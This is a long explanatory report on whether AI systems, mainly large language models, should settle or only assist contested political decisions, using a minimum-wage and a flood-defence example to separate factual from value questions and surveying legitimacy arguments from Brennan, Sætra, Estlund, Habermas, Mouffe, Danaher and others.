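# AI as an arbiter of political disputes: neutrality and democratic legitimacy

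## Political questions, AI arbiters and what legitimacy means

An AI arbiter of political disputes is an artificial intelligence system that settles, or helps to settle, public questions on which citizens disagree. Supporters hope that such a system would draw on more knowledge than politicians do and favour no party. Opponents argue that citizens should make these choices themselves. Some people would use AI only to help citizens reach their own agreements. The systems under discussion are mainly large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language.

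This report covers contested political questions, meaning public questions on which informed citizens disagree about values and often about facts. One example is whether to raise the minimum wage.

### Facts and values in a minimum-wage dispute

Some disagreements over a minimum wage are factual, such as how many workers would get a rise, how many employers would cut jobs and how far prices would go up. Evidence can help answer these questions, even if economists argue about them for decades. But people also disagree about how much a modest gain for many low-paid workers should count against a heavy loss for a few, which measurement cannot settle.

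An invented example shows how the two parts fit together. Suppose a rise in the minimum wage affects 1,000 workers in a town. Of these, 950 keep their jobs and gain £1,500 a year each, or £1.425 million in all. The other 50 lose jobs worth £20,000 a year each, or £1 million in all. Two citizens accept these figures but disagree about the rise, and neither has made a mistake. One counts all pounds equally, finds a net gain of £425,000 and supports the rise. Her neighbour thinks a pound lost by someone thrown out of work matters twice as much as a pound gained by someone who still has a job, so he counts the loss as £2 million and opposes the rise. The verdict reverses once the weight on the losses passes 1.425, the ratio of the total gain to the total loss.

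Facts still matter a good deal. If *n* of the 1,000 workers lose their jobs and *w* is the weight on a pound lost, the rise comes out ahead when

1,500 × (1,000 − *n*) > *w* × 20,000 × *n*.

With 30 job losses instead of 50, the critical weight goes up to about 2.4 and both neighbours support the rise. With 70, it drops to just below 1 and both oppose it. Good research could therefore end their argument without changing anybody's values, but only if the true number is outside the range from 37 to 69, because within it they will disagree however good the research is.

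The example is also too simple because it leaves out the employers and customers who pay for the rise, and each group added to the sum needs its own weight. Some citizens would refuse to do the sum because they think paying workers less than they can live on wrongs them, whatever happens to employment. Part of the weight may be factual, since researchers can study how badly unemployment hurts people, but how much priority the worst-off deserve is a separate question.

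Any arbiter, human or machine, must choose that weight. Even a program that only adds up the pounds uses a weight of 1, which somebody chose by writing the program that way. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that there is no established science for deciding which goal a system for governing society should optimise.

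The economist Milton Friedman thought that political disputes were mostly about what policies would do, rather than how to weigh the results. As the Cato Institute recounts his view, supporters and critics of minimum-wage rises largely shared the same goals but expected different effects, so progress in economics could in principle remove the disagreement, at least among disinterested citizens. Evidence from economists points the other way. *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba, 1998) reports a survey of specialists in labour and public economics at 40 leading research universities, covering their positions on policy proposals, their estimates of the relevant quantities, and their values on matters such as redistribution. The specialists' policy positions followed their values more closely than their estimates. This is a correlation in an old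 survey, and it leaves open whether firmer estimates would have brought the economists closer together. Still, if specialists' disagreements reflect their values, better information alone is unlikely to bring everyone else to agreement.

British practice tries to assign the two kinds of question to different bodies. The Low Pay Commission, an independent body, advises the government on minimum-wage rates. In a July paper on whether the target for the main adult rate should rise, it called the existence and level of a target a political decision and described its own task as advice (Low Pay Commission, 2026). Ministers had already decided, in the *Low Pay Commission Remit 2026* (UK government, 2026), to keep two-thirds of median hourly earnings as the benchmark for the coming year. They asked the commission to consider the labour market, the cost of living, the effect on businesses and the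 wider economy. The remit gives no weights for these factors, so the commission has to make some of the value judgements as part of its technical work.

### Five roles for an AI system

An AI system could take part in such a decision in at least five ways, ordered here from the least delegation to the most.

1. Summarising evidence. The system collects studies of pay and employment and reports their findings, and people do all the weighing. Even so, a summary that dwells on lost jobs and hurries past higher pay will tilt its readers.
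2. Mediating between citizens. To mediate is to help the parties reach an agreement that they themselves accept or reject. An LLM might take in the written views of café owners and cleaners and propose a statement on pay that both groups could sign. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, describe early research on this use.
3. Drafting options. The system writes out several possible rates and timetables with their likely effects. Ministers or voters choose, but only from what is on the list.
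4. Recommending a decision that humans can override. The system proposes one rate, and a weight on jobs against pay is now built into the proposal.
5. Deciding. The system sets the rate, and employers must pay it.

The Low Pay Commission is a human example of the fourth role. The government accepted its recommendations for April 2026 in full, including £12.71 an hour for workers aged 21 and over, according to *LPC recommendations take the National Living Wage to £12.71*. The Commission's next recommendations raise that rate to £13.21 from April 2027. Ministers can reject the advice, and they have to answer for it if they accept it. If they began approving recommendations without examining them, their right to override would be only a formality.

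An arbiter chooses between rival positions, and its choice is binding or people treat it as final. An AI system that decides is an arbiter, and one that recommends becomes an arbiter when nobody seriously considers rejecting its recommendations. In an intermediate arrangement, which *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) calls hybrid, politicians select from decisions that an algorithm has suggested. How much the politicians decide then depends on how different the suggestions are and whether they can ask for others.

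### Where an LLM's political answers come from

An LLM's answer to a political question, such as whether the minimum wage should rise, depends on choices that people made at three stages. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and patterns of opinion in those documents can carry over into its output. In post-training, they adjust the model towards answers that human raters prefer, or towards principles that the company has written down. For example, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that the company rewards its model, Claude, for answers that would not identify it as either conservative or liberal. The third stage is the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives the model before any user's question, which can be changed quickly without retraining. In July 2025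 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instructed its chatbot Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that users soon complained of a shift to the right. According to The Decoder's summary of tests by the *New York Times*, Grok's answers shifted on more than half of the questions, but it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so the new instructions had not overridden everything it learned in training.

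Researchers disagree about how much each stage of training contributes to models' political leanings. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the open training data of three model families. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the balance of opinion in the data correlated strongly with the models' answers (0.88 on average, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and the pattern was mostly present before post-training. The researchers did not alter the data to test whether the models' answers would change, so the correlation does not establish that the data caused them.

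Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, trace the bias to a later stage, post-training. They asked seven small models, before and after post-training, which of two countries had acted more justifiably in scenarios such as the shooting down of an aircraft. Six of the seven were close to neutral beforehand. Post-training moved six of the seven in the direction associated with the developer's home. The three Western models shifted against China, and three of the four Chinese models shifted towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most, from near neutrality to odds of about 18 to one in China's favour.

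The two results conflict less than they appear to. One concerns policy issues and the other concerns loyalty between states, and a company may take more trouble over the second. Models also follow instructions badly before post-training, so a weak answer from one of them is poor evidence that it has no leaning. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that their test may have missed some leanings. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), which studied bias in general, found that much of it was in place early and that later training kept adding to it. An AI arbiter of the minimum wage could therefore acquire some leaning on how to weigh jobs against pay without anyone having decided that it should.

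### Legitimacy, correctness and acceptance

Democratic legitimacy is the right of a decision procedure to bind people who disagree with its result, even when that result is wrong. For example, a parliament can debate honestly, vote fairly and still set a minimum wage that destroys more jobs than anybody expected. Employers who think the rate is too high must still obey the law until parliament changes it, even though it was a mistake. The philosopher John Rawls likewise held that institutions can be legitimate but unjust, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains. Philip Pettit adds the opposite case, in which a state lacks legitimacy because it imposes a just order in the wrong way.

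What David Estlund calls a correctness theory holds that democracy has authority because, and to the extent that, it tends to reach correct decisions. Its supporters have to take an AI arbiter seriously, since a machine that got more answers right than the voters did would seem to have a better claim to authority. Proceduralists reply that citizens share no standard for judging political results, so only a fair procedure can bind them all. Estlund objects that tossing a coin is also fair. Proceduralists usually answer that a coin toss ignores everyone's opinion equally, whereas democratic procedures give each person an equal say and put nobody under the rule of their betters.

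Cristina Lafont also objects to correctness theories on the grounds that knowing the answer gives a person no right to command others, and that citizens are owed a justification for the laws they live under. Joseph Raz, who ties authority to knowledge, accepts that knowledge is not enough but denies that this makes it unnecessary. The minimum-wage example supports the proceduralists on one point, because an expert could be right that 50 people will lose their jobs, but it is much harder to say what would make 1.4 the right weight and 1.5 the wrong one. Someone who believes that moral questions have correct answers can insist that there is a correct weight too, but would still have to persuade the losing side that the machine had found it.

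Perceived legitimacy is whether people regard a decision or procedure as rightful. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in this sense, to mean a belief that makes people willing to obey. Researchers can measure this belief through surveys and behaviour, but they cannot show that it is justified this way, because a skilful propagandist may win acceptance for a rigged procedure. Conversely, Starke and Lünich point out that citizens may reject an AI system even if it produces good decisions by fair and transparent means.

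Political scientists also classify legitimacy by its source. Schmidt and Wood (2019) distinguish three kinds in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, and the British minimum wage illustrates each.

Input legitimacy comes from citizens' participation and the government's response to it. For example, the governing party promised in its manifesto to close the gap between the minimum wage for younger adults and the main rate. In line with this promise, the minimum wage rose in April 2026 by 8.5% for 18- to 20-year-olds and by 4.1% for older workers, according to Brightmine's *National living wage rises today as April 2027 estimate released* (2026).

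Throughput legitimacy depends on the quality of the procedure, meaning whether officials answer for what they do, work in the open and hear those affected. Workers' and employers' representatives sit on the Low Pay Commission alongside independent experts (Low Pay Commission, 2025). Before recommending rates for 2027, the commission invited written evidence on how recent increases had affected workers and employers (Low Pay Commission, 2026).

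Output legitimacy comes from good results. The government appeals to this kind of legitimacy when it credits the minimum wage with lifting millions of workers out of low hourly pay since 1999.

An AI arbiter could fall short on all three kinds of legitimacy. Starke and Lünich note that citizens may have no influence over the data and criteria a system uses, may be unable to follow its reasoning, and may doubt that its decisions are any better. Designers can reduce the second problem by publishing the system's instructions and opening its work to inspection. But Schmidt and Wood observe that a well-run process does not make up for thin participation or poor results, even though scholars often allow participation and results to make up for each other. Publishing the weight of 1.425, for example, would show citizens what the system had chosen for them without giving them any part in the choice.

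## The case for letting AI decide

The case for an AI arbiter rests mostly on output legitimacy. At its strongest, the argument has four steps.

1. Voters and the politicians they elect are often ill-informed, biased and short-sighted, and their decisions are worse for it.
2. On some disputes an AI system would judge the evidence better, and it has no seat to defend.
3. People have a right to competent decisions when those decisions bind them.
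4. Governments should therefore hand some disputes to AI.

### The complaint against voters and politicians

The philosopher Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) is the best-known recent case against the competence of voters. He argues that most people have little reason to inform themselves because one vote almost never changes a national result. He sorts citizens into "hobbits", who know and care little about politics, "hooligans", who follow it as fans follow a football team, and "vulcans", who weigh evidence coolly. In his view, very few people are vulcans, and politicians who want to keep their seats must please the rest.

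Some evidence suggests that elections also encourage short-sighted policy. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with federal spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, which the researchers estimated saved about 15 dollars of later damage for every dollar spent. A politician who faces an election next year therefore has a reason to skimp on flood defences, while an AI system doesn't unless somebody gives it one.

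Brennan compares the electorate to a jury. If jurors convict a man without listening to the evidence, or because they dislike his race, he has a complaint even if he is guilty. Laws also take away people's liberty and property by force, so Brennan thinks citizens have a similar right not to live under the decisions of an incompetent body. He rejects the argument that voters are free to make their own mistakes, because most of the harm from a voter's mistake falls on other people.

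Brennan's remedy is epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, which could mean extra votes for people who pass an exam. In a version closer to an AI arbiter, everyone votes, answers a short test of political facts and gives details such as age and income. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everybody had known the answers, and the government acts on that estimate instead of the actual vote count. Brennan does not claim to have proved that any of this would work. He thinks of democracy as a tool and would replace it only with something that performed better in practice.

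It is easier to show that voters are poorly informed than to show that an AI arbiter would decide better. People who know very little about economics can still tell that a government has made them poorer and vote it out, but they could not vote out an unelected arbiter.

### Sætra's magical decision box

Brennan writes about human voters, but Sætra extends the argument to AI in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (2020). He says politics should first settle a society's fundamental values and then carry out the policies that serve them best. If AI is better than people at finding such policies in some areas, it should have the power to find them and put them into effect. He calls the defence shallow partly because it sets aside several problems, including biased systems and lost liberty. It also assumes that AI is superior to people, which he did not think was true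 in 2020.

To test the idea, Sætra imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin that takes people's goals and limits and returns policies. In rigorous tests it does much better than human experts and makes no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons. He would be willing to use it, because politicians already act on expert advice that they cannot fully follow, and citizens could judge the box by whether it brought them closer to their goals.

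People would still choose those goals. Suppose an elected council gives lost pay double weight, as the second neighbour did in the minimum-wage example. The rise is then worth making if at most 36 of the 1,000 workers lose their jobs. The box would forecast that number, and if it forecast better than the government's economists, the council would make fewer mistakes. But by choosing the weight, the council has already settled what the two neighbours were arguing about. If it had only told the box to help the low-paid without doing too much harm to employment, the box would have had to choose the weight itself. Real political goals are usually that vague, often because vagueness allowed their supporters to agree on them.

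The box also has a record of success that would be hard to establish for a real system. A chess program wins or loses within hours, but the results of a minimum-wage rise take longer to judge and are less clear. Sætra's own examples are modest. In one, an AI system designed tax policies that both raised productivity and reduced inequality, but only in a simulation. Governments have not delegated nearly this much to AI, although Albania has given an AI system the title of minister.

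Sætra considers five objections: that people need political activity, that they will not regard a government as legitimate unless they take part in it, that machines cannot be moral, that nobody can follow their reasoning, and that nobody answers for their mistakes. He replies to the first two that citizens would still debate values, and that more people might join in once politics was about values alone. He would hold either the system's producers or a human council responsible for mistakes. He also insists on backup systems, close supervision and human control of society's basic goals.

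As Sætra words it, the objection about participation concerns only perceived legitimacy, the subject of surveys on public support for AI decision-makers. Even a complete answer to it would leave open whether people ought to accept such a government. Sætra also concedes that most companies building these systems want to maximise profit, which weakens the claim that a machine has nothing to defend.

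### AI-written fact checks

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, proposes a much smaller role for AI. In *AI Referees Can Help*, Tang (2026) proposes public AI referees that would shift online debates from whose side someone is on to what is happening. The second question is mostly factual, and answering it does not settle policy choices such as the level of a minimum wage.

The closest thing to a field test of an AI referee is Community Notes, where users of the social network X write short, sourced notes on misleading posts. An algorithm favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other, and only notes that score highly enough appear in public. X now also lets outside developers connect AI systems that write notes, and these notes are labelled as AI-written.

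Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one of these systems from November 2025 to January 2026. One model searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to find sources from across the political spectrum. Another decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. They scored "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. For each rater's political leaning, they used the platform's estimate, which is based on past ratings.

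Raters in every political group gave the AI notes better marks on average, but the lead was about 0.10 among both centrist and left-leaning raters and only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

Only 13.07% of AI notes were shown publicly, against 18.02% of human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings (a median of 22 against 51), and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When they rescored the notes using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. This lead was small. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two tied in 71% of comparisons, the AI note won 15.8% and the human note won 13.2%.

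These ratings measure helpfulness, not accuracy, though raters did think the AI notes had better sources and were less argumentative. The AI's lead was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful. Its main weakness was that raters more often marked its notes as unnecessary (36.6% against 25.7%), often because it had treated a joke or a personal opinion as a false claim. This weakness matters more for an arbiter, which has to distinguish facts from values if it is supposed to settle the facts and leave the values to citizens.

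People also keep the final say in this scheme, because their ratings determine which notes the public sees, whoever wrote them (*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, 2026). In a collaborative version, raters can also suggest changes to an AI draft (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). The evidence therefore supports using AI to write fact checks for people to judge, but has little bearing on whether AI should rule on them.

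### An AI arbitrator for building disputes

Commercial arbitration, in which two parties agree to let a private third party settle their dispute instead of a court, comes closer to letting AI make a ruling. The American Arbitration Association, a large not-for-profit provider, opened its "AI arbitrator" in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses, according to its *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that claims can be worth up to $25,000.

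Both sides upload their arguments and evidence. The system summarises the case, and the parties check the summary for mistakes. A human arbitrator reviews the summary and the parties' comments, and confirms how the system should structure its legal analysis. The system then drafts an award, but the human arbitrator makes the final decision, revising the draft where necessary before issuing it. The parties never see the draft, according to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*.

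The association says that early tests showed savings of 20–25% in time and at least 35% in cost. But as of March 2026 the system had not produced any awards, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel notes in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The savings also don't show whether its awards would be fairer or more accurate than a person's.

A builder and a customer who disagree about an unpaid invoice already have a contract and a body of law for interpreting it. The system's developers trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards, which are reasonable examples of how to apply those rules. In Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025), the arbitration lawyers Bates and Torres-Fowler think these disputes suit the tool because they are small, fairly standardised and often governed by well-developed contracts. The association answers "not yet" when asked whether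 the tool suits complex or subjective cases. In a dispute over the minimum wage, there is no contract that sets how to weigh jobs against pay. A model trained on past minimum wages would learn what governments had chosen, and they may not have chosen well.

Either the builder or the customer can also refuse the AI system and have an ordinary arbitrator hear the case. If both accept it and it gets the answer wrong, the loss is limited and mostly theirs. But an employer who distrusts a minimum wage set by an AI system still has to pay it, as does every other employer in the country.

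Even consent may not be enough to make a machine's ruling binding. The law professor Imre Szalai argues that American courts should enforce AI awards when the parties knowingly agreed to them. Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, replies that people may agree to follow a machine's decision, just as they may agree to follow an astrologer's, but that the decision is not an arbitration award under the 1925 federal law, which assumes a human arbitrator. He adds that a human arbitrator signs the award and can be held accountable for misconduct, while nobody takes that responsibility for a machine's decision.

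In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award in which AI had invented every legal citation. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reads the ruling as allowing AI to assist an arbitrator but not to drive the decision. Similarly, California's bill SB 574 stops arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*. If lawmakers and judges want a human to decide private disputes over money, it would be odd for them to accept less in political disputes, where the decision binds a whole country.

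### Estlund's objection

Even if better evidence showed that AI systems clearly made better policy than parliaments, the philosopher David Estlund would still deny that this gave them, or anyone acting on their advice, the right to rule. His *Democratic Authority* (2008) examines the old argument for government by experts, which starts from the claims that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know those answers better than others do. Estlund is willing to grant both claims, but he rejects the conclusion that knowing better entitles those people to give orders. A surgeon may know which operation a patient needs, but has no right to operate on an adult who understands the risks and refuses.

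In Estlund's view, a government may force people to obey only if it can offer a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. Not every point of view qualifies, so a fanatic cannot veto a government by refusing to listen. But people of many religions and moral outlooks do qualify, and whichever experts anyone proposes, some of these people will reasonably doubt them. Those doubts remain even if the experts are right, so being right cannot give the experts authority.

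Estlund defends democracy on the grounds that it makes better decisions than a coin toss would, and that its supporters can show this in terms acceptable to all qualified points of view. Rule by the wisest might do better still, but reasonable people disagree about who the wisest are.

Some of those doubts concern the experts' backgrounds. In Sætra's summary, Estlund argues that extra votes for graduates would favour already privileged groups, who might bring their biases with them. Sætra thinks this objection is weaker when applied to machines, and that no particular group would have reason to object to a magical box that no human had made. But humans do make LLMs, and a conservative who learns of the leftward tilt that Ceron and colleagues found in training data has reasonable grounds to doubt a model's rulings on welfare, even if that model turns out to be fair.

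Estlund's requirement depends heavily on who counts as qualified, and critics can fairly complain that he leaves this rather open. Almost any government, including a democratic one, would fail the requirement if nearly everyone counted as qualified, but a well-tested machine would meet it if everyone who distrusts the machine were excluded.

### Can good results justify authority?

Brennan answers Estlund by arguing that incompetent people have no right to rule others, just as a drunk juror has no right to a say in the verdict. This avoids Estlund's objection because Brennan does not claim that knowledgeable people have earned a right to rule, but it doesn't establish who should rule instead. When a judge dismisses a bad jury, the court calls another under rules that everyone knew before the trial, rather than letting the cleverest person in the public gallery decide the case.

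Brennan's supporters can also turn the acceptability requirement against elections by asking why the many reasonable people who doubt that most voters understand taxation should obey the majority. Estlund answers that giving some people more power than others needs a special justification, whereas equal votes do not mark anyone as inferior. This answer is weaker against an AI arbiter because, as Sætra observes, citizens under an AI technocracy would be equally excluded from making policy, so no class of voters would rank above another. However, the people who write the system's instructions could have far more power than any graduate with an extra vote.

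A bolder reply is to reject Estlund's requirement. On the instrumental view, which the philosopher Richard Arneson defends, nobody has a basic right to a share of political power, and people should live under whichever system produces the best results over time, including protection of their other rights. If an AI system could run the response to an epidemic and save 100,000 more lives than ministers would, keeping the ministers in charge for the sake of a fair procedure would be very hard to justify to the people who would die as a result.

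An example in Estlund's own book gives this view some support. He imagines a flight attendant who, after a crash, orders an unhurt passenger to help the injured. The passenger does not accept her authority, but Estlund thinks he has a duty to obey anyway, because it was wrong of him not to accept it. An instrumentalist could argue that citizens who reject a life-saving machine have the same duty. The analogy works best where people share a goal as plainly as those passengers do and can see for themselves whether the orders are helping. Parts of an epidemic response meet these conditions, but closing schools to protect the old does not.

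If an AI system imposed a rise in a town's minimum wage and 50 people lost their jobs, a resident who gives lost pay double weight would still think the town worse off. The system's defenders could not win him over by pointing to its results, because the results are what he objects to. If they told him he was wrong to weigh lost pay so heavily, they would be asking him to obey because they know better. Estlund rejects that step from knowing better to having a right to be obeyed.

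AI could still help both neighbours a great deal. If a system found a timetable for the rise that cut the job losses to 30, both would support it without giving way on values. Such a plan needs no arbiter, because ministers could publish it and parliament could vote for it. The case for making the system's decision binding is strongest where elected politicians would predictably reject such plans, as they might with flood defences that win no votes. A parliament that recognised this weakness could delegate a narrow question to the system and keep the power to take it back, as many have done in giving central banks control of interest rates, though critics would call that depoliticisation.

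## The case against removing decisions from politics, and the defence of limited delegation

Depoliticisation means moving a decision out of open political contest or presenting it as purely technical. Critics objected to it long before anyone proposed an AI arbiter, and most of them were concerned with economic policy. Defenders reply that every democracy already delegates some decisions to unelected bodies, often for good reasons.

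### Habermas on technical and practical questions

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made an early and influential version of the criticism in his essay *Technology and Science as "Ideology"* (1968). The essay relies on a distinction between technical and practical questions, which he explains most plainly in a lecture from the same year, *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies*. Technical questions are about how best to reach a given goal, while practical questions, in his sense, are about which norms people should live by together. In the minimum-wage example, how many jobs are at risk is a technical question, and how much weight to give a lost job is a practical one.

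Habermas argues that Western governments had begun to treat politics as if it contained only technical questions. After the crises of unregulated capitalism, they took on the task of keeping the economy stable and growing, and they offered voters welfare, job security and stable incomes in return for loyalty. Politics became largely a matter of preventing problems. Preventing a recession looks like a job for specialists, who don't need a public debate and could even be hindered by one, since citizens might ask why growth should come first. The arrangement therefore works best when most people stay out of politics, except to choose between rival teams of administrators at elections. It seems reasonable even to the people it excludes if they believe that scientific progress determines what a government must do, because they then see nothing to vote on.

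The essay is a sketch, and Habermas admits that its sweeping historical claims serve only to illustrate his scheme. He also says that no country had begun to practise government by technicians. People were not obviously depoliticised in 1968, a year of mass protests, although he saw the student movement as a reaction against the condition he described.

Habermas was answering Herbert Marcuse, who thought that the interests of the powerful shape the design of technology itself. Habermas saw machines as extensions of human limbs, senses and brains that any society would need, and he thought the danger lay in applying technical reasoning to practical questions. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg later objected that this view implicitly depoliticises technology, a criticism that Oraldi (2023) examines in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*. Marcuse and Feenberg seem closer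 to the truth about LLMs. Unlike a turbine, an LLM may already lean one way on questions such as redistribution before any government uses it. A government that gave an LLM only the technical half of a dispute might still adopt somebody else's answers to the practical half.

### Why politicians give decisions away

Habermas says little about how politicians depoliticise an issue, but *Depoliticisation* (2006), by the political scientists Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller, distinguishes three tactics. Politicians can hand a decision to a body at arm's length, as the British government did in 1997 when it let the Bank of England set interest rates. They can bind themselves to a published rule, such as a limit on borrowing. Or they can persuade voters that no real choice exists, for instance because global markets would punish any other policy. Flinders and Buller think the word "depoliticisation"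 is slightly misleading, because the politics continues elsewhere. Politicians then deal with the issue indirectly and can deny responsibility when something goes wrong.

An AI arbiter would suit all three tactics. A minister could let a system run by a separate agency set the minimum wage, promise to follow its output, and tell workers who lost their jobs that the data had left no alternative. If she could also edit the system's instructions, she would avoid most of the blame while keeping much of her control over the decision.

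The political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects for a different reason. In *On the Political* (2005) she argues that conflict between groups is a permanent part of politics, and that democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. She was criticising the centrist politics of Tony Blair's time, when the main parties had converged and presented their policies as what any sensible person would want. In her view, this left people without a respectable way to express conflicts that still existed, and some of them turned to right-wing populists who offered them a real opponent. *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation* (Wamsley, 2024) reports that researchers on depoliticisation have since studied the populist backlash against technocratic government.

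It is hard to show that consensus politics caused the backlash. Populism has also done well in the United States, where voters have had a sharp choice between parties for decades. Mouffe's argument also depends on opponents respecting the same democratic institutions, and she says less about how people who hate each other come to do that.

Mouffe and Habermas give different reasons to object to an AI arbiter. Habermas believes that free and equal discussion could in principle lead to norms that everyone has good reason to accept, so an arbiter does harm by cutting the discussion short. Mouffe thinks every settlement excludes somebody, and that calling it reasonable only hides the exclusion. She would want someone who opposes a minimum-wage rise to know that he lost to people with other priorities, and to be able to beat them next time. If he hears instead that an impartial system has found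 the answer, he has no adversary to defeat and is expected to correct his own view.

### Algorithms and values laundering

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher applies this kind of worry to computers. By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. In his example of tax enforcement, software might pick out people to audit only when an official asks. It might also work constantly and issue recommendations or even court summonses that officials could decline to carry out, or run the whole process alone. Danaher argues that an official's veto may be a weak safeguard, because some systems rely on patterns too complex for a person to understand, and an official who can't follow a recommendation is badly placed to reject it.

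Danaher distinguishes this concern, which he calls opacity, from the complaint that companies and governments collect data in secret. Better privacy law might deal with the secrecy, but an opaque system could protect everyone's privacy and still leave people unable to follow or influence public decisions. He models his argument on Estlund's treatment of rule by experts, and assumes that legitimacy depends on both good results and good procedures. Algorithms may well produce better results, so people will keep adopting them at the expense of good procedures. He concludes that resisting these systems would be morally undesirable, given what they can do, and that a satisfactory way of living with them will be hard to find.

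He had data-mining software in mind. Unlike such software, an LLM can explain its answers in fluent English, but the explanation may have little to do with what produced them. Nicholas Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, warns that if courts demanded written reasons from AI systems, they would invite rationalisation after the fact. He accepts that human officials also rationalise, and that the law has never been good at catching them.

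Caputo, a legal scholar who is fairly hopeful about AI in government, sorts the work of American agencies into three types. Officials who decide benefit claims apply fairly definite criteria to large numbers of cases, and he thinks AI could make their decisions more accurate and easier to understand. Officials who write technical rules, such as air-quality standards, must combine science, economics and policy, and AI could help outsiders inspect their reasoning. He is most worried about decisions that depend on contested values, such as how much privacy to give up for security. An AI system that claimed to resolve these would risk "values laundering", hiding a moral choice behind an appearance of neutrality. In these cases, Caputo would limit AI to setting out the options and showing who wins and loses from each.

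Flood defences make a good illustration of values laundering because the sum looks so innocent. Suppose a barrier costs £100 million today and will prevent £300 million of damage in 30 years' time. Economists usually count a future pound as worth less than a present one, at a discount rate of *r* a year, so the barrier is worth building if

300 / (1 + *r*)³⁰ > 100.

At a rate of 2%, the future benefit is worth about £166 million today and the barrier goes ahead. At 7%, it is worth about £39 million and the town stays unprotected. The decision changes at roughly 3.7%. Part of the rate is factual, since money not spent on the barrier could earn a return elsewhere, but part is a moral judgement about how much people today owe to people in 30 years. A system that reports only that "benefits exceed costs" has made that judgement without disclosing it. Human economists can do the same with a spreadsheet,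 and Caputo notes that scholars were making this complaint about scientific advice long before LLMs.

### Three complaints that need different remedies

Critics of AI decision-making often treat three complaints as one: the system hides a choice of values, citizens lose the power to contest that choice, and they lose the habit of judging such questions for themselves. A remedy for one of these complaints may not address the others.

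The agency can address a hidden choice by publishing its discount rate and showing how the result changes under other rates. Caputo suggests that AI could produce this kind of analysis for members of Congress who want to check an agency's work. If AI made such checks easy enough to be routine, it might expose more hidden value choices than it concealed.

Losing the power to contest a decision is a separate harm. Andrew Sorota writes in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* that "a decision explained is still a decision imposed". His example is the Dutch government's use of automated systems to police welfare benefits, which led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families and contributed to the government's resignation in 2021. Harsh rules and unsympathetic officials were also to blame. But the families needed someone with the authority and willingness to overturn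 the systems' findings more than they needed a clearer account of how they had been classified.

The worry about habit would remain even if a system disclosed everything and citizens could overrule it at any time. A town could publish the weight given to lost jobs and hold a meeting every year to reconsider it, but nobody might come because the machine has always handled it. John Stuart Mill raised the same worry in 1861 about a perfectly wise and benevolent despot, asking what sort of people would grow up if he did all their public thinking for them. Sorota describes an official who seldom overrides the software, partly because the institution discourages it and partly because he has forgotten how.

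There is little evidence for the complaint that delegating decisions weakens citizens' judgement. Sorota cites a Pew Research Center study in which people opened far fewer links when Google put an AI summary above its search results, but a change in how people search the web is weak evidence that they are becoming worse citizens. People also have limited time for politics, so leaving interest rates to a central bank may free them to think about schools. The complaint seems most plausible as a reason to limit how much a society delegates in total, because delegating any single decision is unlikely to ruin anyone's judgement.

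### Pettit and Majone in defence of delegation

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends some depoliticisation on democratic grounds. His *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004) starts from the ideal of deliberative democracy, in which governments decide by weighing public reasons, and points out that elected politicians are sometimes badly placed to do this because even well-meaning ones want to keep their seats. For that reason, they should not draw the boundaries of their own constituencies. Criminal sentencing raises a similar problem, because one terrible crime can lead parties to compete to sound toughest, whatever the evidence on which sentences work. Pettit would give such decisions to bodies at arm's length from parliament.

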